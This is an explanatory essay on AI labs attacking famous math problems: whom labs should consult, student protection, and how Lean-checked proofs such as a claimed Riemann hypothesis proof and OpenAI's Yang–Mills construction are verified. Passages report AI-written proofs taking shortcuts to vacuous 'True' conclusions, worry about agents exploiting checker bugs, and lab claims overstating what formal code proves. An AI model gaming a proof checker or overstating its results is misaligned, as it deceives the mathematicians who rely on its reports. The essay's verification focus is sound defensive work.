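A lab may need to write to only three or four people about an obscure conjecture, but hundreds of researchers have a stake in a famous one, and they want different things. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many were optimistic about how AI would affect their own work, at least in the near future. They also stressed that solving open problems is only one of the many goals of mathematics.

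No committee can easily speak for all these people. Hairer, one of AGMAI's nine members, says the group "clearly don't form a representative sample" and that any advice it gives will upset a sizable part of the profession. The medallists did not consult widely on their declaration. Tao regretted this when he posted it, but said the matter was too urgent to wait. Pachter found this ironic, because the declaration criticized AI companies for rushing to announce results.

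AGMAI's request that labs stop avoids this difficulty, since a lab that stops doesn't need to find anyone to ask. It isn't clear how many mathematicians support the request. AGMAI's survey drew more than 600 replies, but it asked about releasing results responsibly, and AGMAI claims the support of a "clear plurality" only for the recommendations it drew up in response. Gowers declined to sign the medallists' declaration but is a member of AGMAI. The two positions are consistent, because AGMAI objects to labs using models that outsiders cannot use, and a lab could satisfy it by releasing a model before trying hard problems on it.

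A lab that goes ahead anyway can still make a reasonable effort by writing to whoever posed the problem, the keeper of any list it appears on and anyone who has recently published on it, and by posting a notice for everyone else. A company that can run a model on 4,000 problems can also send several thousand emails, although mathematicians might soon get tired of answering them.

### Whether an expert should have a veto

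The main argument for a veto is that a lab can ignore advice. AGMAI says it has no decision-making power at any company, and an individual specialist has even less influence. If a specialist could refuse, the lab would have to listen to their reasons and might offer something in return for their agreement, such as a delay or a joint project. Specialists could also speak more freely, since a right to refuse would remove much of the risk that kept Buckmaster from telling OpenAI what he was working on.

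But a veto would give whoever posed a problem a power over labs that they have never had over colleagues. On a famous problem, one refusal would override everyone who wanted the answer, including the problem-solvers whom Gowers defends. The person refusing would often have a project of their own under threat. A veto also has no natural end. Juhász asks people who want to exclude AI from a problem to explain how the public benefits, and it's hard to see how the public would benefit from a refusal that still applied 20 years later.

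For a published problem, the case against a veto is stronger than the case for one. But a narrower right seems justified for someone who tells a lab about an unpublished method in confidence. They should be able to forbid the lab to use that method, though the lab could still try the same problem in another way. This right comes from the promise of confidence, so it doesn't depend on any of the premises about open problems.

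### What restraint achieves if others go ahead

Anderson calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field." In his experiment with the combinatorics list, he gave the public models no mathematical help and mostly typed variations on "Keep going!" Yet he says that if a journal editor had asked him for a quick opinion in the old days, he might well have called the two unchecked papers worth refereeing. "Anyone can do what I did, and therefore many people will," he writes. If a public model can solve a problem, a lab doesn't protect anyone by keeping its internal model away from that problem.

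The hardest problems are different. Anderson thinks solving a Millennium Problem would probably take millions of dollars' worth of computation, which few people outside the labs can afford. Labs' internal models can also solve some problems that public models cannot yet. Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures give a rough idea of the gap. The public GPT-6 Astra solved five of them, while 17 had been solved by late October, many in OpenAI's release that month. If a lab holds back on such a problem, the people working on it probably gain some months before a public model catches up, which could be enough for a student to finish a thesis.

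Rival labs can cut that time short. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and both have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If only one had held back, the other would still have published, so labs would have to agree jointly to hold back on such problems. AGMAI's request has had little visible effect so far. Within ten weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published results from internal models, though some of that work may have begun before the request.

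Restraint might still help to keep mathematics open. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, says that some colleagues have told him they will no longer post preprints. He has seen trainees rush papers online for fear that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work, and he now tells his students to be more careful about what they share. Auffinger suspects that mathematicians used to share ideas freely partly because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much work. Public models have reduced that work for everyone, so even perfect behavior by the labs could not bring back the old conditions. But only a few companies can set 10,000 agents to work on a rumor, and a promise from them not to do so would remove the greatest threat if people believed it.

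### Duties that survive the objections

A lab can reject the veto and still have obligations to the people working on a problem. Four of the possible duties depend on the argument to different degrees.

| Duty | What the lab does | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice without veto | Tells specialists that it plans to attempt a problem, and considers their replies | 1 and 3 |
| Waiting period | Delays its attempt for a fixed time | 1 and 2, with 3 to learn who needs the time |
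| Leaving students' problems alone | Skips a problem while a student is working on it | 1, with 3 to learn which problems these are |
| Offering the model | Lets specialists use it on the problem themselves | 2 and 3 |

Giving notice should be acceptable even to Juhász, since it blocks nothing. Its main drawback is that it shows which problems the lab thinks it can solve, and a rival who hears about it may start work at once. The lab could reveal less by sending notices about hundreds of problems at a time. A notice could also discourage people from continuing their own work, and if the model then failed, they would have given up for nothing.

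Genetics offers a partial precedent for a waiting period, and Auffinger suggests mathematicians might learn from it. During the Human Genome Project, the Bermuda Principles called for rapid public release of DNA sequence data. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to balance this openness with recognition for the people who produced the data, and gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies. Auffinger does not know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. Labs could leave a problem alone for six months after someone posts a promising approach to it, which would give people a reason to post early.

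Any waiting period should come before the lab attempts the problem. AGMAI calls for labs to release significant results as soon as possible, and if a lab solved a problem and then withheld the proof for six months, other people would spend that time on a question it had already answered. A waiting period is harder to justify for a lab that explains its proofs well, because it does less of the damage described in premise 2.

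Students need protection even from a lab that explains everything, because a well-written proof can still take away the new result that a thesis was supposed to contain. The duty to protect students therefore doesn't depend on premise 2. It also doesn't conflict with Gowers, who agrees that people learn by trying to solve problems. Buckmaster (2026) argues in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* that mathematicians have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs and to recognize their contributions.

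The difficulty is telling labs which problems to avoid. A public register of thesis topics would also give a list of targets to anyone with a subscription to a good model. An adviser could instead answer privately when a lab asked, if the lab promised not to use or pass on the information. The protection would also need a time limit, or an adviser could keep labs out of a whole area by giving its problems to a series of students. Participants in the Harvard CMSA summit suggest that, for now, departments might let job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. Young mathematicians would then at least not have to send their best ideas to dozens of hiring committees.

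A lab that offered specialists its model could see the problem solved without excluding them. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked AGMAI's request that labs stop, and also welcomed what he describes as its remark that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Specialists who used such a model themselves could choose the question, follow the argument as it developed and explain it afterwards. Google DeepMind's work with Pagano is a small example.

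But if only a few people get access to the model, they gain a large advantage over everyone else in their field. Wider access would still not make researchers equal to the lab, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took several million dollars' worth of computation. And a student with the model would have to compete with everyone else who had it.

On 5 September, three days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight, rather than the first to solve a problem. This would not require labs to consult anyone, and the argument for it needs only premise 1. But such a race would be much harder to judge than the present one, because mathematicians would have to agree on what counts as an insight, whereas a proof assistant can check a proof.

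## Checking a proof by computer

A proof assistant can check a proof that nobody has read, which matters now that AI models write proofs too long for anyone to read. But people still have to make sure that the theorem the proof assistant checked is the one they asked about. Some answers avoid this difficulty because anyone who knows a little calculus can check them by hand.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

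On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known statement in algebra. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he used Anthropic's model Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian matrix of such a map records how fast each output changes with each input. If the matrix's determinant is not zero at some point, the map can be undone close to that point, so it sends different points there to different places. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place is enough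 to refute the conjecture.

The counterexample takes (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*u*, *v*, *w*), where

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The calculation takes the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix of derivatives of *u*, *v* and *w* with respect to *x*, *y* and *z*. When *x* and *y* are both zero, the rows of the matrix are (0, 0, 1), (3*z*, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2 for every *z*. At other points the entries are longer, but every term containing a variable still cancels, leaving −2.

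The map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so *u* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, *v* = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and *w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions and in every higher dimension. It remains open in two dimensions.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant could have had degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 1,329 nonconstant terms, and here all of them must vanish. The map has degree seven, and a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed.

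Tao also explains where the three points come from. The map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be written as such a product in three ways, because any of the three factors can serve as the linear polynomial.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement, so people could accept it without relying on that explanation or trusting Anthropic.

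### How Lean checks a long proof

Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so no calculation can check every case individually. People and programs take several steps to check a proof in Lean. A very small theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even, can illustrate these steps.

Someone first writes the formal statement, usually with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. Mathlib defines an even number as one that equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. The formal version of "the sum of two even numbers is even" is therefore that if *m* = *a* + *a* for some *a*, and *n* = *b* + *b* for some *b*, then *m* + *n* = *r* + *r* for some *r*.

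The formal proof has to supply that last *r*, which here is *a* + *b*, and show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). It does this by citing library theorems about reordering and regrouping sums. Authors usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean expands into the individual steps.

The kernel then checks the expanded proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only the machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. In this logic a proof is an object, and a statement describes what kind of object would prove it. For the even numbers, the object is a pair of the number *a* + *b* and a proof of the equation. The kernel works out the object's kind by applying fixed rules, then compares it with the statement. This check does not depend on how the author found the proof, so a correct kernel rejects an invalid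 step whether it comes from a faulty tactic or an unreliable AI model.

Every proof also rests on axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, and Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Three are standard:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- One can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- If one groups objects by treating related ones as the same, the related objects do become equal.

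Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. For example, an author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will continue but add an axiom to the list to mark the gap.

In a large AI-written project, one of the thousands of files could also change what a word in the theorem means. AGMAI therefore asks labs to supply a challenge file, which contains the agreed statement with "sorry" in place of the proof. A program called comparator checks the lab's proof against this file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, a successful run guarantees that the lab's theorem has the same statement as the challenge, that it uses only axioms from an agreed list, and that the kernel accepts it. If the challenge file imports only Mathlib, a reader can check its few lines and ignore everything else the lab wrote.

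This guarantee depends on several conditions, including that the kernel is correct and that the proof's code cannot escape from the sandbox, the closed-off part of the computer where comparator runs it. The less someone trusts the author, the more precautions they need. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from those that may be meant to mislead.

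### Bugs in the checker

Lean has had bugs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can evaluate an expression with its ordinary evaluator or, for speed, by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the two methods gave different answers about whether a short piece of text was empty. Together the two answers form a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

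Lean's developers opened a fix for the underlying memory problem about 90 minutes after the report and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days. The example also shows why people look at a theorem's list of axioms, which normally includes an extra axiom if the theorem relies on compiled code.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because everything else depends on it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he says some people also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

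The usual protection against a kernel bug is to export the proof to a file and check it with several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. A flaw in Lean's logic could still go undetected, because every faithful kernel would reproduce it. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this too, because it comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. One still has to trust whatever checked that formal proof, but a flaw would now have to go undetected by two quite different kinds of check.

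### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Even a kernel with no bugs can confirm the wrong theorem, so a person usually has to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches the original problem. This match is called statement fidelity.

Suppose someone wants to know whether two positive cubes can add up to a third, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. They move everything to one side of the equation and write this in Lean, where ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

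```
∃ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ c^3 - b^3 - a^3 = 0
```

In ordinary arithmetic, this would be a false claim that three such cubes exist. In Lean it is true, because there are no negative natural numbers and Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1, Lean calculates 1 − 1 = 0 and then 0 − 1 = 0, and the equation holds.

The statement is true only because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 1 − 1 is 0. An AI model asked to prove or disprove it would find (1, 1, 1) at once, and someone careless could then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem fails for cubes. The kernel would accept the proof, and so would Comparator if the challenge file contained the same mistake. Writing `a^3 + b^3 = c^3` fixes the problem, as does using integers, for which 1 − 1 − 1 is −1.

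Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. His misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem omits the requirement that the numbers be positive, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it. A mistake like this wastes effort, but the person attempting the proof will probably notice it. The earlier mistake about cubes is more dangerous because it makes the problem easier, and someone who solves it has no reason to recheck the statement.

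AI labs can release hundreds of results at once, and the Lean code for some of them may not prove what the paper claims. About 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and Buzzard says that in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself. He suspects that OpenAI published some formalizations before they were finished. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who hears that a result "comes with a Lean proof" will naturally assume that the proof covers the main theorem.

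A person who knows Lean can read a short statement in a minute, but reading takes much longer when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib does not yet have. When Buzzard wrote, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. To be sure that Axiom proved the right theorem, a reader would have to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no regular family.

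He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. The proof is evidence that the statement isn't too strong, but the statement could still be too weak. If the definitions left out one of the 26 groups, the classification would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were so loose that it covered too many groups, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

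### Assumptions and missing arguments

An author can also assume a difficult result instead of proving it. If they declare it as an axiom, Lean's list of axioms will include it. If they make it a condition of the theorem, as in "if Smith's theorem holds, then …", the list won't show it, and only someone who reads the theorem's statement will notice. The assumption may be harmless. AGMAI accepts that a lab may have to rely on standard results that nobody has formalized yet, and asks only that the lab say so clearly.

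Assumptions are harder to spot inside a definition. Someone could define a "regular fluid" as one whose speed stays finite, then prove that every regular fluid avoids blowup. The theorem would be true but almost trivial, because the definition already assumes the conclusion.

In July 2025, Jonathan Washburn, a technology entrepreneur new to Lean, asked its users for feedback on what he described as a complete proof of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem (Washburn, 2025, *New Member*). One replied that the code did not compile. Another pointed to a step that was supposed to turn one description of a quantum theory into another, but instead constructed a theory with an empty list of fields and concluded "True", a statement that always holds. Successful compilation would not have revealed this flaw. Washburn said he had not acted in bad faith, blamed some of the problems on AI's tendency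 to take shortcuts, and began trying to repair the code.

A check of the Lean code does not necessarily apply to the paper published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, because a valid proof exists, but a mathematician who learns the method from the written version cannot rely on Lean to have caught a mistake there. Labs could reduce this risk by linking each step in the paper to its formal counterpart, and AGMAI says machine-readable links would be helpful.

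### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof only as Lean code. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

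With no paper to read, outsiders first had to decide whether the statement was right. The zeta function is the sum of 1/*n*<sup>*s*</sup> over all positive whole numbers *n*. The sum converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

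Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). It states that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This statement was written before the proof and for other purposes, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

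The exclusion of the point 1 shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler and Stoll's construction involves 1/0 at that point, which Lean defines as 0, and zeta of 1 comes out at about −0.977. The formal statement Loeffler first announced did not exclude 1, as Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is not 0, so the exclusion makes no logical difference.

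Volunteers then began checking the proof itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded each step in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several finished on the day of the announcement:

| Check | What it could have caught | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | Missing or broken code | 16:43 |
| Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | Invalid steps that got past the ordinary build | About 18:17 |
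| Running nanoda, a kernel written in the language Rust, on the full exported proof | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| Running con-leche on the full exported proof | Flaws in Lean's logic, as well as bugs | 21:19, after 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Comparing the statements with a challenge file, using con-leche | A theorem that only looked like the right one | 21:19 |
| Running lean4lean, another independent checker, on every file | Bugs in the other kernels | About 21:55 |

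Sutherland also found that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. If those files had differed, somebody could have changed the definition of zeta without changing the wording of the statement.

No checker rejected the proof, but some runs did not finish. lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one of the constructions used.

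The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Its reasons follow four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier: whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. This file, on which the kernels ran, contains only data, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with the kernels.

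The communities' statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file, but Maier reports that this run, and the kernel stages of comparator, had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. This discrepancy matters little, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file individually and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Maier also quotes Sutherland, who told Scientific American that the risk of something "fishy" was "approximately zero".

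Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model helped find the proof, but this matters less because others have run them too. He published the files and the commands, and anyone with a 64-thread machine and about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. Some checks need more hardware. In an earlier project, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

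Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of zeta can check Robin's inequality instead, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't mention zeta. Under this inequality, for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide *n* is less than *e*<sup>*γ*</sup>*n* log log *n*, where *γ* is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to obtain the inequality. The combined proof passed a full comparator run. A reader needs far less background to check the statement of the inequality, and it would be remarkable for a misstated hypothesis to lead to exactly the right one.

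The release contains four further theorems, three of them about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Mathematicians often call the Riemann hypothesis for these functions the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though that name can also include much larger families of functions that the proof does not cover. The formal statements about L-functions came with the release, so they lacked the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's version of the original hypothesis had received. Artificial Wasteland tested them by removing one condition at a time. Two of them require the real part of *s* to be greater than 0. They would be false if they allowed it to equal 0, because some L-functions have zeros there.

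### A proof without a reader

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft. Readers can ask Masullo what he meant, whether or not he can repair those problems.

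According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Lean proof from beginning to end. The four-page note gives some idea of the strategy, which starts from Stepanov's method. That method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it. He acknowledges that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, but he expects it to become much simpler and plans to write it up properly.

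On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a shorter, rewritten version of the proof that runs to about 76,000 lines in its compact edition, and Sutherland built and checked that too, according to Artificial Wasteland. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took 20 work-years. Lines in different proof languages are only roughly comparable, so the new version may not be as short as it looks. People had a written proof of the Kepler conjecture before they formalized it, but for the Riemann hypothesis they have to start from the code.

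## Checking by experts, and why physics problems need it

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions. An expert can also judge whether the theorem answers the question people were asking, whether anyone can understand the argument well enough to reuse it, and whether it is new. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts agreed within a day that the theorem was the right one, because Mathlib already had a formal statement they trusted. Checking OpenAI's result on quantum Yang–Mills theory took five physicists several weeks, and they found that the formal theorem was at first not quite strong enough.

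### What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced Yang-Mills theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Physicists used these theories all the time without a proof that they exist. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physics blog, explains that physicists had well-tested approximations and simulations, but nobody had rigorously defined the theory they were approximating.

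Calculating the square root of 2 gives 1.4, then 1.41, then 1.414. Someone who could produce more digits, but could not prove that the list settles down, would not know whether it approached any number. Physicists face a similar difficulty when they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and repeat their calculations on finer and finer grids. One way to show that the theory exists is to prove that the answers settle down as the grid becomes infinitely fine, and that the result behaves like a quantum field theory.

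The Clay Institute's official description of the problem, by Jaffe and Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, sets out what that behavior is. In plain words:

- Energy is never negative, and there is exactly one state of lowest energy, the vacuum.
- The theory obeys special relativity, so observers moving at different steady speeds find the same laws.
- The fields in two regions that no light signal can connect are independent of each other.
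- The fields correspond to the ones in Yang and Mills's equations, and at very short distances they agree with the predictions physicists already make.

Only the last condition is specific to Yang–Mills theory. A free field, whose particles do not interact, satisfies the other three. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) constructs the free field in four dimensions in Lean and proves that it satisfies a standard list of axioms. Lean would therefore accept a theorem that "a quantum field theory exists in four dimensions" even if the proof did not involve Yang–Mills theory.

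The second half of the prize problem is the mass gap. Jaffe and Witten want a proof that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed amount more energy than the vacuum. In the classical theory, which ignores quantum effects, Yang–Mills waves have no mass and travel at the speed of light. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) recounts that Yang, at 96, remembered how much this had troubled him and Mills. Their theory implied charged particles with no mass, which nobody had seen. They published anyway, partly because the theory was beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had found something similar earlier but hadn't published it. Physicists now expect the quantum theory of the strong force to have a mass gap, which would explain why that force has such a short range. Experiments and computer simulations support this, but a proof that the theory exists does not prove that it has a mass gap.

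### One question with several precise versions

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means. The question "does quantum Yang–Mills theory exist?" becomes precise only after someone has made several choices, which can lead to theorems of very different strength:

- The size of space: one can work in infinite space or in a finite box whose opposite sides join up. Jaffe and Witten wrote that a full construction in a box would be a major breakthrough, but that no known method showed how to let the box grow without limit.
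- The number of dimensions: mathematicians had already constructed interacting theories in two and three dimensions, counting time as one of them. The prize problem requires four.
- The symmetry: every Yang–Mills theory has a symmetry group, which for the strong force is one called SU(3). A proof for SU(3) alone would not be enough, because the prize problem covers a whole infinite class of groups.
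- The axioms: physicists and mathematicians have written several lists of what a quantum field theory must satisfy. Some lists are equivalent, but Jaffe and Witten hoped that people would go on refining them, and asked only for properties "at least as strong" as those in two published sources.

A formal statement can also leave out the physics entirely. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a version of the Yang–Mills problem that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy. In the real theory, the field determines its curvature, which corresponds to the electric and magnetic fields in electromagnetism. In this Lean version, someone can choose the field and the curvature separately, and can use any group to represent the symmetries of relativity, even one unconnected to the theory's energy. A physicist who reads the definitions would object to these choices, which Lean does not check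 for.

People can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether it describes nature. The Standard Model is the theory of all the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity. OpenAI said its October material included an existence proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model". In a post on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an unnamed critic who calls this description fraudulent because the construction has no Higgs field. Jaffe and Witten explain that the Higgs field's value in the vacuum gives the weak nuclear force its short range and leaves electromagnetism as the only long-range force in that part of the theory. If the critic is right about the construction, OpenAI's description was wrong, but not necessarily meant to deceive. No reply from OpenAI had come to light by early December.

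Another OpenAI project, also from October, proposes a definition of the Standard Model on a grid. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, Nathaniel Craig, a University of California, Santa Barbara physicist visiting the company, describes it as a candidate definition. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, but the most natural way to put a left-handed particle on a grid produces an unwanted right-handed partner. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger had found a way to keep only the left-handed particles. Their method left one quantity, a phase, undetermined for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years. Craig had a strategy for fixing the phase but couldn't prove that it worked in every case he needed, and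 GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof.

A physicist who wants something to simulate might accept Craig's grid as a definition of the Standard Model, while a mathematician could still ask whether the theory holds as the grid becomes infinitely fine. Both standards are reasonable, and a proof that meets one does not automatically meet the other.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI asked David Gross to be the shepherd, or outside organizer, for its physics results, and he assembled a committee of five. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances. Arthur Jaffe wrote the official prize problem with Witten and helped to found the rigorous study of quantum fields. Michael Douglas had followed progress on the problem for 20 years and had helped to formalize the free field. The other two, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are known as mathematically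 skilled physicists, though the 4 gravitons blogger knew of no direct connection between them and the existence problem.

DoNews reports that OpenAI wanted its expert groups to understand and verify the proofs, write explanations that people could follow, check which earlier work the proofs used, and decide how to release everything. The committee's task also included quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to Yang–Mills theory, and completions of the Standard Model, according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

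The committee began with pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks or other matter. The committee's statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." In an earlier statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the informal one.

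The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The existence half of the prize problem is therefore solved, but the problem as a whole remains open because the mass gap has not been proved.

That sequence of events is the best evidence in this case for what experts add. The original theorem passed Lean's checks, and OpenAI's claim turned out to be true, but the theorem did not yet prove the claim. People discovered this only by asking what else could satisfy the theorem's statement. Mathematicians had been able to do this work in advance for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a formal statement of it. Yang–Mills theory had no comparable statement, so the committee had to decide what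 a good one would require when it already had a finished proof to assess.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on. The committee's statement does not name the papers, but decades of relevant work existed. Jaffe and Witten described partial results for Yang–Mills theory in a four-dimensional box and thought that known methods could probably complete the construction there. A Lean check could not have caught the missing credit, because missing credit does not affect whether a proof is valid.

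### How long to hold a proof back

Mathematicians objected to the committee keeping OpenAI's files private while it worked. Lausson (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 written pages would have to wait. Lausson (2026) then reported, in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, that the Lean files were due on GitHub on 10 November, with part of the material still missing. On 25 November, a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee released everything else it had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about.

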